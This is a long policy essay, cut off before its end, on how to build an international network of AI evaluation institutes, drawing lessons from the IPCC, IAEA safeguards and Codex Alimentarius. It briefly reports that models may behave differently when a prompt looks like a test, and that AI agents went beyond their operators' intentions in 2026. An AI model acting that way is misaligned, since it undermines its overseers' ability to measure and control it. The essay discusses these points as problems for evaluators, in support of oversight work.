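# Designing an international network of AI evaluation institutes: lessons from the IPCC, IAEA safeguards and Codex Alimentarius

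## What are AI evaluation institutes, and what links them today?

An AI evaluation institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and studies how to test them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, both called the AI Safety Institute. Other governments soon followed, either creating a new body or assigning the work to an existing office. Nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network of these institutes. Its members compare methods, occasionally run joint tests and publish guidance. They are not bound by a treaty, and companies do not have to give the network access to unreleased models.

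Whether this loose network is enough depends on what governments want from it. It may work well for advice on how to run a good test, but it looks much weaker if the aim is a finding about a dangerous model that the United States, the European Union and China would all take seriously. Such a finding needs evidence from inside companies, and rival states must be willing to trust it. Climate science, nuclear inspection and food safety faced versions of this problem decades ago. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the food-standards commission Codex Alimentarius deal with it in those fields, and their record could help in designing a stronger network for AI.

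### What an evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can get it to do. To test whether a new model can answer graduate-level science questions, for example, an institute's staff might collect a few hundred multiple-choice questions, put them to the model one at a time, and use a program to mark the answers. They would then compare the model's score with that of human scientists who answered the same questions, because without that comparison they couldn't tell whether a score of 40% was good or bad.

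Even a quiz this simple can mislead, and the institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), lists many of the reasons in its guidance for evaluators. A model that was trained on the questions will score too high, which is a reason to keep them private. A model with internet access may look the answers up. A model may also refuse to answer, or behave differently when the wording suggests a test. And a prompt that works for one model may confuse another, so that the score reflects the prompt rather than the model's ability. Evaluators deal with that last problem through capability elicitation, which means adjusting the prompts, tools and settings until the test shows what the model can do. They will underestimate the model if they do too little of this, but doing too much on the same few questions tunes the model to the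 test.

Other evaluations are much harder to run. Some give the model tools and a long task to carry out alone. Others attack the safeguards meant to stop it from helping criminals. In a "human uplift" study, researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only, say, internet search. Ministers tend to hear about results from these harder evaluations. For example, in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the UK minister for AI told Parliament that the UK institute had found that the length of cyber tasks the most capable models at a given time ("frontier models") could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were well ahead of even that trend.

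### Why governments want their own tests

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that set out the new institute's job, gave several reasons for a government to fund tests of AI models when developers already run their own. Companies' safety research followed no common standard of quality. Most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, where nobody else could verify the results, and those companies were under commercial pressure. The paper also argued that only a government can run some tests, because they draw on very sensitive national security knowledge.

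Only this last reason calls for a *state* institute. A competent private auditor could check a company's arithmetic and has no product to sell. But testing whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent requires graders who know how to make one, and governments do not share that knowledge with private auditors.

According to the same paper, evaluations might miss the limits of a model's abilities, and the institute would not declare any system "safe". The institute hoped to provide an early warning system. Tests run by institutes independent of developers can also go wrong. Narayan's statement listed the UK institute, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, among the organisations that reported incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended.

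### What each institute may do

The institutes look alike from a distance, but their legal powers and their budgets differ a great deal.

The UK institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, does research and testing. The 2023 paper stated that it "is not a regulator", gave it no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and made its exchange of information with companies voluntary. It cannot compel a developer to hand anything over. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading models before their release by arrangement with the companies. It was once part of the technology ministry, but the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page now places it in the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced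 that its scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government.

The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. In June 2025 the commerce secretary told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). This mandate gives it no power to compel companies. ABC News' *Staff at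 the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's. It also reported that in late 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited another outlet.

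The EU AI Office is a regulator. It enforces the EU's AI Act, and evaluating general-purpose models for "systemic risk" is one part of that work. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 survey by the think tank CFG, called the office an outlier because it was the only member of the group with regulatory powers, and doubted whether it could do an institute's job at all. CFG pointed out that a body which enforces rules on companies may find it harder to win their trust. That seems right, and the problem could affect the rest of the network too, because a company may be less willing to show British researchers an awkward result if it can reach an office with the power to act on it.

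Japan set up its institute in February 2024 within its Information-technology Promotion Agency. It studies how to design and carry out evaluations and does research towards possible standards. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups it with the British and American institutes as technical government bodies with a safety mandate and no regulatory powers. Singapore instead designated an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre, as its AI safety institute in 2024. The centre was founded in 2022 with a grant of 50 million Singapore dollars, and it works on testing, on the safe design of models, and on ways to tell people where AI-generated content comes from. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues could not yet tell whether the designation had changed the centre's work. The centre has since become an active member of the network, taking a leading part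 in the first joint test and publishing an essay on how to test whole AI systems rather than just the models inside them.

### How the Network came about

The idea of linking the institutes became official at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, when leaders of ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". Their declaration, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), does not commit them to any action. Its list of possible steps, from sharing information about models to building evaluations together, begins with "may include", and several items are qualified with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

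Six months later the institutes met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It had the same ten members then as it does today: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined without having signed in Seoul, while Germany and Italy signed there but are not members in their own right.

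The American institute was the Network's first chair. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch*, the fact sheet for the meeting, records a joint mission statement and the results of a first joint testing exercise. In such an exercise, several institutes run the same evaluation on the same model and compare results. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led this one, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it makes things up when it should rely only on a given text. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Governments and foundations also pledged more than $11 million, all for research on AI-generated content rather than for running the Network.

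Members met again in Vancouver, where, according to the Australian government, they still described their purpose as advancing "AI safety science". At their next meeting, in San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "safety" from the network's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK's appointment as Network Coordinator. It attributed the change to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". The new name is also narrower. The founding mission statement covered a common understanding of AI safety risks *and mitigations*, while the 2025 announcement dealt with measurement and with public trust as a condition for wider use of AI. If the network only measures, its members have less to disagree about, but they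 can also say less when a result is bad.

In February 2026 the renamed Network published a list of points on which its members agreed, for instance that evaluators should fix their objectives in advance and report their uncertainty. In July 2026 it met in Seoul alongside a large machine-learning conference, and companies and civil society groups attended. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported that the Network completed its first best-practice document as it met, and that it would next give particular attention to tests of AI agents.

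### What the Network does not have

The Network is based on the Seoul statement of intent and the mission statement that the institutes adopted in San Francisco. There is no treaty, so members have no legal obligation to participate.

The Network also has no permanent secretariat. The San Francisco fact sheet left "governance, structure, and meeting cadence" for members to discuss, and one national institute now does the coordinating for the rest. The United States used to chair the Network, and the United Kingdom now coordinates it. This arrangement is cheap, but it makes what the Network can get done depend on the budget and politics of whichever country holds the post, and the state of the US centre in 2026 shows how quickly those can change.

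The Network also has no right of access to models. When the UK institute gets access to a model before release, it does so under its own arrangements with the developer, and the Network's published commitments don't entitle the other nine members to the same access. The institutes needed no permission for their first joint test because they chose a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, Meta had already put online for anyone to download.

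Finally, the members have published no agreement on what they will tell one another. Some pairs have their own arrangements, such as the UK-US partnership on model evaluations that CFG described. But *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the AI Security Institute's February 2026 summary of the San Diego discussions, lists what evaluators should share and what they should hold back as an open question. By July the Canadian institute had responded with an essay favouring as much openness as possible, except about such things as data on chemical or biological hazards. This position is sensible, but it comes from one institute, and the essay is more about what evaluators publish than what governments share with each other in confidence.

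### Three tests for an international body

Three questions help to judge how much these gaps matter. They apply equally well to the Network, the IPCC, IAEA safeguards, Codex Alimentarius and any new design.

The Network's findings need to convince people who would rather not accept them, such as a company whose model did badly or a government that doesn't want to act. They are more likely to accept a result if the method is sound, outsiders can check the work, and the testers have no stake in the outcome. The Network has put most of its effort into method. Outsiders will find it harder to check the work now that a founding member no longer publishes.

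An AI evaluation institute needs access to models before release, often with the safeguards switched off, and to enough of the developer's records to interpret the results. Some members of the Network have part of this access, but the Network as a body has none.

One test of the network is whether rivals accept it, because friendly countries can agree on a great deal without changing the behaviour of anyone outside their group. China is not a member, and NIST said one aim of American participation was to "counter authoritarian influence", which is unlikely to encourage China to join.

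The answers can conflict. Inspectors who see company secrets have to keep them, which makes the inspectors' conclusions harder for outsiders to check. Admitting a rival state may widen acceptance but also give companies a reason to show less. The older bodies are worth studying in some detail because each had to make trade-offs like these, and they made different ones. The British government noted in its 2023 paper that several of its ideas for exchanging information had parallels in nuclear power and food safety.

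The IPCC, which two United Nations bodies founded in 1988, produces expert assessments of existing scientific evidence. It does not conduct new tests or inspections. Scientists write its reports, and governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

The IAEA, founded in 1957, uses safeguards to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites, measure the material there and compare what they find with what the state has declared.

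The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies set up in the early 1960s, writes international food standards, including limits on pesticide residues and additives. The standards are voluntary, but they serve as a benchmark under world trade rules when one country challenges another's restrictions on food imports.

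## How does the IPCC get rival governments to accept its findings?

In March 2023 the IPCC's member governments agreed that human activities "have unequivocally caused global warming". Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023), an independent record of the session, quotes the sentence, which opens the summary they adopted. The panel's 195 members decide by consensus, so Saudi Arabia and Russia, both major oil exporters, could have delayed the sentence but did not.

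Governments find it harder to ignore the IPCC because they take part in making its reports. Scientists write the reports, but governments commission them, comment on the drafts and agree the wording of the summary. The very strong evidence for human-caused warming also helps, though governments have ignored strong evidence on other subjects.

### From outline to summary

A report begins when the member governments, who together form "the Panel", decide to have one. At the start of each five- to eight-year cycle, they elect a Bureau of experts to lead the work. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and how to adapt to them, and mitigation, which mostly means cutting emissions. Each group has two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country.

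Governments then approve an outline of each report, and they fight over it. According to *Governmental approval*, a scholarly chapter, oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" to divert attention from the main causes of warming. Such objections have a limited effect because the outline leaves the report's authors a lot of freedom in how they treat each topic.

Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau all nominate authors. Hughes describes how they are selected in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a study for the designers of a similar panel on drug-resistant infections. Some governments pass on every name they receive, and others make their own selection first. The Bureau members of each working group choose from the CVs, and the Panel approves the final list, considering geographical and gender balance as well as expertise.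 A government can therefore leave an inconvenient scientist off its own list, but it can't decide alone who writes a chapter. Most authors work for universities or government agencies, and none are paid for this work.

IPCC authors assess the published research and write a first draft, which outside experts review. A second draft goes to experts and governments. The authors must respond to the comments in writing, and review editors for each chapter check that the authors have dealt properly with the substantive ones. In the Sixth Assessment, 234 authors wrote the physical science report and received 78,007 comments. The impacts report had 270 authors and 62,418 comments, and the mitigation report had 278 authors and 59,212 comments. Together, the three reports received almost 200,000 comments, or about 255 for each author.

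The summary for policymakers comes last. Governments send written comments on the draft and then meet, often for a week or more, to approve it line by line. A Bureau member chairs the session, and delegates propose changes to each sentence until nobody objects. The authors attend and can resist any wording that the chapters don't support. If delegates cannot agree, the rules allow their differing views to be recorded.

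Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without debating each line as they do with the summary. When a delegation gets a sentence removed from the summary, the evidence for it usually stays in the report. The IPCC (2013) last amended its rules for preparing reports in October 2013.

During the first two assessments, Hughes recounts, environmental organisations and industry lobbies could intervene in approval sessions while governments went through the text. The Panel curtailed this in 1995, when people at one session saw the Global Climate Coalition, an American industry group, interacting with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations in ways that appeared to slow the session down. Observers can still nominate authors and comment on drafts. AI developers would have at least as much at stake in a summary of their own models' risks as those lobbies had in the climate assessments, so an AI body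 would need a rule on observer interventions from the start.

### What "likely" means

The IPCC gives its authors a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, called calibrated language, which has two scales. This limits arguments among delegates, who could otherwise spend days debating whether warming "may" or "will" reach a certain level.

The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging how much good evidence there is, and how far it agrees. The likelihood scale gives the probability of an outcome, and authors use it when they can put numbers on their uncertainty:

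| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The Sixth Assessment uses both scales in its finding on "equilibrium climate sensitivity", the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C, in which it had high confidence. This means it put the chance that the true figure lies in that range at two in three or more, and that several kinds of good evidence agreed. It also gave a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C, with at least a 90% chance of containing the true figure, but it had high confidence only in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper end. A finance minister can see from this that the evidence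 against very low warming is strong, while the evidence against very high warming is weaker.

Readers do not always understand the IPCC's likelihood terms as it defines them. When the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed volunteers sentences from its reports, many took "very likely" to mean well under 90%. Printing the number next to the word helps. Delegates in an approval session do know the definitions, so a delegate who wants to replace "very likely" with "likely" is asking for a lower probability in front of the scientists who estimated it.

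### Why governments stand by the text, and what it costs

A government that has approved a summary has no legal duty to act on it, but the process binds it informally. Before the session, its officials have to read the draft, consult other ministries and settle a national position. Hughes reports that this work builds competence inside governments and gives them a sense of "ownership" of the result. The government then agrees to each sentence at the session, so its negotiators would look foolish if they disputed one at the next round of climate talks. This lets the talks start from a shared set of facts. Keating (2026) notes in *Q&A*, an explainer for the climate news site Carbon Brief, that observers have credited the 2013 and 2014 reports with informing the temperature goal of the 2015 Paris Agreement.

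The drawback of the consensus rule is that any government can hold out, so the Panel has to accommodate every strongly held objection, including those that have little to do with science. For food standards, Codex instead separates the experts who assess a risk from the governments that set the limit.

Governments can cut a lot from a summary before they approve it, as they did in Berlin in April 2014 with the Fifth Assessment's summary on mitigation. The draft had graphs that grouped countries by income and showed how each group's emissions had changed, with striking growth in upper-middle-income countries, including China. Several developing countries objected. The 1992 UN climate convention divides countries by a different list and puts heavier duties on the richer ones, and a new grouping in a document approved by every government could become an argument for redrawing that list. Governments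 were not close to consensus, so the graphs were removed from the summary, though they stayed in the full report. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained afterwards that governments had also deleted nearly three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject.

Anyone could still find the missing graphs in the full report, but few ministers read it. In her chapter *Politics of approval*, Hughes describes how sentences and figures from the summaries are reused in ministers' speeches, press coverage and government reports. She argues that this is why the struggle over climate change within the IPCC is most visible when governments approve the summaries.

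Berlin was not typical, however. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016), Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts of recent summaries with the approved versions. Government review and approval generally lengthened the summaries, by between 17% and 53%, but politically sensitive passages shrank when governments failed to agree on them. In the one summary the researchers followed through every stage, most changes came before the approval session, as authors revised the text for clarity and rigour. At the session, delegates mostly pressed for relevance to policy, more examples and finer shades of expert judgement. So governments usually improve or lengthen a summary, and occasionally remove much of a section. A summary of AI risks would probably lose its passages on the companies furthest ahead, since their home country would have the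 most to fear from those passages.

### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The IPCC's best-known mistake came from its authors and review editors, not from government delegates. The Fourth Assessment's 2007 report on impacts put the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 at "very high" if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. Glaciers that large could not melt so fast. The authors had taken the date from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a magazine's account of one scientist's views. Some reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors left it in and the review editors did not stop them. The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010.

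The claim appeared in a chapter and not in the summary, so governments had never gone through it line by line. Their approval gives them a stake in the text, but it is a poor check on the science, whose accuracy depends on authors and reviewers doing their jobs.

According to a briefing by Hicks and Ward on how the reports are produced, the IPCC invited the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review its procedures. The council reported in August 2010 that the assessment process had been successful overall. It recommended that review editors use their authority and that the IPCC handle sources from outside scientific journals more clearly, adopt a conflict-of-interest policy, and set up a committee that could act between sessions. It also found that the impacts report gave high confidence to some statements with little evidence behind them.

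The IPCC acted on much of this quickly. In 2011 it set up an Executive Committee to deal with problems between sessions and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. That November, in Kampala, it made decisions on review quality, anonymous reviewing and approval sessions, and revised its rulebook (IPCC, 2011). It also has a protocol for handling possible errors in its published reports. It helped that the people who reviewed the IPCC were outsiders with their own scientific standing, because an inquiry by its own Bureau would have satisfied few of its critics.

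### Six sessions without a timetable

The procedure has run into more serious trouble since 2024. The Seventh Assessment began in July 2023. In January 2024 governments agreed to finish its synthesis report in 2029, but they could not agree on dates for the three working group reports that come before it. They failed again at each of the next five sessions, most recently in Addis Ababa in October 2026.

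Governments disagree about whether to finish all three reports in time for the second "global stocktake", the five-yearly review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement. The stocktake ends at the UN climate summit in November 2028 and is meant to guide the next round of national targets. Many developed countries, small island states and least developed countries want the reports finished by then, while India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya are among those that want more time. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), a report for the campaign group Third World Network, lists the four options still under consideration in Addis Ababa. The fastest would finish the reports in May, July and September 2028, and the slowest in May 2028, April 2029 and July 2029.

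Supporters of the earlier date, 2028, argue that the reports should reach governments when they are about to make decisions. A stocktake without the reports would rest on older science, and one expert told Keating that states hostile to the Paris Agreement would use the gap to weaken it. In allAfrica's *Kenya Says IPCC Report Delay Debate Is About Capacity, Not Politics* (2026), supporters also point out that the most vulnerable countries cannot afford to produce their own assessments and rely on the IPCC's.

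The other side argues that haste would shut developing countries out. The Bureau selected the authors only in August 2025, which leaves them less than three years. Kenya's IPCC representative told reporters that many scientists in developing countries get no time off from their regular jobs for the work, and that Africa has long been under-represented. Saudi Arabia complained of overlapping reviews and of approval sessions held too close together. Russia wanted more time for authors and reviewers. India added that the IPCC exists to inform the world about warming in general, and should not organise its work around one diplomatic process. It also pointed out that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, and that even on the fastest of the four timetables only the physical science report would be ready by then.

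Critics see self-interest behind these arguments. Laurence Tubiana, who heads the European Climate Foundation, called the push for delay "a political enterprise", and Saudi Arabia and Russia do gain from a weaker stocktake. Kenya's position is harder to explain that way, since the country gets 90% of its electricity from renewable sources. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that governments in both camps cited the need to include developing countries.

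Poor countries on both sides of the argument are struggling to keep up. *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal* (Varadhan, 2026) reports that the Addis Ababa meeting broke up after it overran and many delegates from least developed countries and small island states had to leave. A negotiator from Chad, which wants the reports by 2028, told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part when the session resumed online in December. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, sensibly says that rich countries could pay for more support without delaying anything.

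The deadlock also favours the countries that wanted a later publication date. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting notes that Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned that publication by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. In December governments put the question off until they meet in Singapore in March 2027. If Skea was right, this has already ruled out publication by the end of 2028, even though governments never agreed to a later date.

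### Money and the American exit

By late 2026 the quarrel had spread to the budget. Some governments opposed spending plans because the plans seemed to favour one timetable, and the Addis Ababa meeting ended with no budget for 2027. The IPCC had some money, but its secretariat could not have spent it on everyday work or authors' meetings without an agreed budget.

Governments reached a deal early on 4 December 2026, after three days of online talks. The IPCC announced that it could continue work on all its planned reports. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that Robert Vautard, a co-chair for physical science, called that announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading" because the work would go on "under very difficult conditions". The budget is only partial, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December talks quotes Skea calling it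 a "severe compromise".

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to withdraw the United States from 66 international bodies, including the IPCC, "as soon as possible". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the IPCC among organisations outside the United Nations, although two UN bodies founded it.

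No treaty governs membership of the IPCC, so the United States had nothing formal to leave and just stopped attending. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the withdrawal, American officials missed the March 2025 session, their country's first absence since 1988, and the one after it. The government nominated no authors for the Seventh Assessment, but 55 authors from American institutions joined by other routes. American funding is harder to replace. The United States has given about $67 million over the IPCC's history, some 30% of all voluntary contributions, and it paid nothing in 2025. Other countries made up the difference when it cut funding in 2017, but this time total contributions were already falling.

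The reports can go ahead without the Americans, and the science will probably be about as good. But an American government that took no part in approving a summary can say it never agreed to it, and the IPCC's method depends on governments being unable to say that. The geographer Mike Hulme told Inside Climate News, in *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*, that "we may be seeing a fraying of the tacit assumptions" behind the IPCC. One of those assumptions was surely that governments would rather take part in the approval than stay away, however much they disliked a finding.

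### No power to obtain secrets

Even when governments cooperate, the IPCC works only with what others have made available, because it has no right to demand documents from anyone. Its authors may use sources from outside scientific journals, but reviewers must be able to see them, so a report can't rely on data that a company gives an author in confidence.

Climate scientists can often work around a government that does not report its data, because much of the evidence is public. The United States failed to report its national emissions in 2025, in breach of its treaty obligations. Robbie Andrew, a researcher at the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, told Carbon Brief that outside groups could still "get pretty close" to the official figures for carbon dioxide. They can calculate emissions from energy fairly easily when they have detailed energy data, but emissions from farming and land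 use are much harder to calculate.

Outsiders have no data on unreleased AI models comparable to energy statistics. A panel like the IPCC, such as the UN's new scientific panel on AI, can assess the tests that companies and institutes choose to publish, but it cannot assess alarming findings that a developer's staff keep to themselves.

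## How do nuclear inspectors see what states and companies keep secret?

Unlike IPCC scientists, IAEA inspectors have a legal right to inspect sites in person. They enter plants that governments treat as state secrets and companies treat as trade secrets, weigh the uranium, take samples and leave cameras running. Governments granted this right by treaty in exchange for benefits, and attached conditions that still determine what inspectors see and miss. These conditions are as important as the right of entry, which is where calls for an "IAEA for AI" usually start.

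### What states got in return

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, allows five members to have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire them and lets the IAEA check all its peaceful nuclear activities. In return, these members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The safeguards textbook *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019) reports that many states without nuclear weapons consider the five's progress "grudging and inadequate". The five reply that they cannot be expected to disarm without credible assurance that everyone else is keeping the bargain.

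In 1967, before the treaty existed, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to inspections that only countries without weapons would have to accept, according to the US State Department's *Application of Safeguards in the United States*. Their nuclear companies competed with American ones and did not want to be the only ones with inspectors in their plants. The United States responded by offering its own civilian plants for inspection, and the other four nuclear powers later made similar offers. These inspections cover only selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. They can't keep the nuclear powers from getting weapons they already have, but they made the system look fairer to the countries without weapons, which carry most of the burden.

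Each state without nuclear weapons signs an agreement modelled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. The state declares all its nuclear material, describes the plants that hold it, and reports every later change. The IAEA then checks these accounts with its own measurements, seals containers and installs cameras. Its inspectors visit regularly, usually with a day to a week's notice, though they can make some routine visits unannounced.

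The model agreement also restricts the inspectors. On routine visits they may go only to "strategic points" agreed with the state in advance. They may not operate any equipment, and the state can send an escort with them. Their time is limited too, to a sixth of an inspector's working year, or 50 days, for a reactor.

### The material balance

Inspectors check nuclear material much as an auditor checks a warehouse. For each part of a plant they calculate:

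*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 250 kg. It should then hold 550 kg. If a physical count finds 547 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. The plant may have lost it, made a measurement error or left it stuck in the pipes, or someone may have taken it.

The IAEA judges such gaps against the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms lists this as 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The glossary also estimates that a state would need seven to ten days to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium,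 so inspectors have to check plutonium more often.

The method works well for a small store but badly for a very large plant. If a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel, a measurement error of 0.3% amounts to 24 kg, or three significant quantities.

If the 24 kg is the standard error of the annual balance and errors follow a bell curve, the IAEA has to ignore any gap below about 39 kg to keep false alarms to no more than one year in twenty. A state that took 8 kg would then set off the alarm only about one year in ten. It would have to take about 79 kg, nearly ten bombs' worth, before the IAEA had a 95% chance of noticing from the annual balance.

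Better measurement reduces the problem but cannot remove it, because some material really does get lost inside large plants. In an enrichment plant, uranium collects in crevices and coats new surfaces. IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a 2019 guide, advises designers to avoid sharp corners and dead ends for this reason. Inspectors also compare the gaps over several years. Random errors should roughly cancel out, so if a plant always seems to lose a little, the cause is either a faulty scale or theft.

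The IAEA therefore adds seals and cameras. If inspectors have measured a container and its seal is still intact on their next visit, they don't need to measure it again. A camera over the only exit can reveal a removal that the accounts would miss.

Some plants also use a "mailbox", a record in which the operator enters each change of stock soon after it happens and cannot alter the entry later. The operator then keeps the cylinder in an agreed place for a set time, in case inspectors choose to check it. Because the operator must commit to each entry before it knows which ones inspectors will test, a few random visits can deter false entries across a large number of records.

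### How the IAEA protects secrets

The IAEA's founding Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information they learn in their work. The IAEA's model agreement repeats this duty and also limits what staff learn by allowing the agency to request only the minimum information it needs. If a state considers a design particularly sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to examine it on the state's premises, so the documents need not be sent to Vienna. The 2019 guide suggests keeping such documents on site under two seals, one belonging to the state and one to the IAEA.

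A state can also ask for a special accounting boundary around a secret stage of production. Inspectors then measure everything that goes in and comes out, without examining the machinery inside. This works well when the inspectors' question is about quantities.

The drawback of the IAEA's confidentiality rules is that outsiders see very little of the evidence. The agency can give specific findings to its 35-country Board of Governors, but it can publish even a summary of a country's nuclear material only if the Board decides to and that country agrees. For most countries, the public therefore gets a one-sentence conclusion and has to trust it. Newspapers can quote the agency's confidential reports on Iran mainly because someone leaks them.

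States have a say in who inspects them, too. The director general gives the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse, without having to give a reason. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can take the matter to the Board.

A state's right to refuse inspectors reassures governments that fear spies, but it is easy to abuse. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, condemned the decision, though Iran was entitled to make it. A state can choose whom to remove, and losing inspectors who know a plant well is worse than losing the same number of newcomers.

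### Inside the centrifuge hall

The IAEA's hardest secrecy problem came from plants that enrich uranium with centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards and the lighter uranium-235 collects nearer the middle. Each machine enriches the uranium only slightly, so operators connect many in "cascades". Uranium for most power reactors contains less than 5% uranium-235, while uranium for a bomb usually contains about 90%. The same machines can produce both if the operator changes the piping or feeds the product through again.

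Centrifuge designs are valuable to a commercial rival, and even more valuable to a country that wants a bomb. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs from the Netherlands, and he later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. An inspector who remembers too much about the machines could also spread the technology that inspections are meant to control.

At first, operators kept inspectors out of the enrichment halls. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews by the American national laboratory PNNL, IAEA veteran Demetrius Perricos recalls that his inspectors asked to enter the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands and were refused. They could work outside the hall, but from there they could not rule out that the plant was diverting uranium or enriching it further than declared.

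Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, found from government papers that the argument lasted more than a decade. The project that ended it brought together the IAEA, the European inspectorate Euratom, the United States, Japan, Australia and the three countries behind the enrichment company Urenco, which were Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. The Urenco partners quarrelled among themselves, and by late 1981 the British and Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal for Almelo. Some participants also disagreed about whether inspectors should look for undeclared activity. They never settled that question, but agreeing on what an inspector could do in the hall was enough to end the argument.

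Their solution, in February 1983, was "limited-frequency unannounced access". Inspectors do most of their work outside the hall, where they weigh cylinders and sample the uranium going in and out. A few times a year they can also demand to enter the hall without warning. The operator has to admit them within two hours, which is enough time to cover a sensitive part but not to rebuild the pipework.

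Once inside, the inspectors can follow an agreed route and compare the pipes with the plant's declared design, looking for pipes that should not be there and hidden points where someone could add or remove uranium. They can also hold a radiation detector against a pipe. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, the project wanted this test to give a "go/no-go" answer on whether the gas is below 20% uranium-235. The inspectors learn whether the plant is making highly enriched uranium without learning exactly how well it performs.

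This was an early form of managed access, in which the host arranges an inspection so that inspectors can answer their question without seeing unrelated secrets. It depends on everyone agreeing on the question beforehand. Almelo's inspectors needed to know where the uranium went and how enriched it was, and they could learn both without seeing the rotors. Walker concludes that the Urenco partnership slowed the talks, but that the result, together with the value of three countries sharing one enrichment business, was probably better than anything the Dutch would have negotiated alone.

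### Brazil's screens

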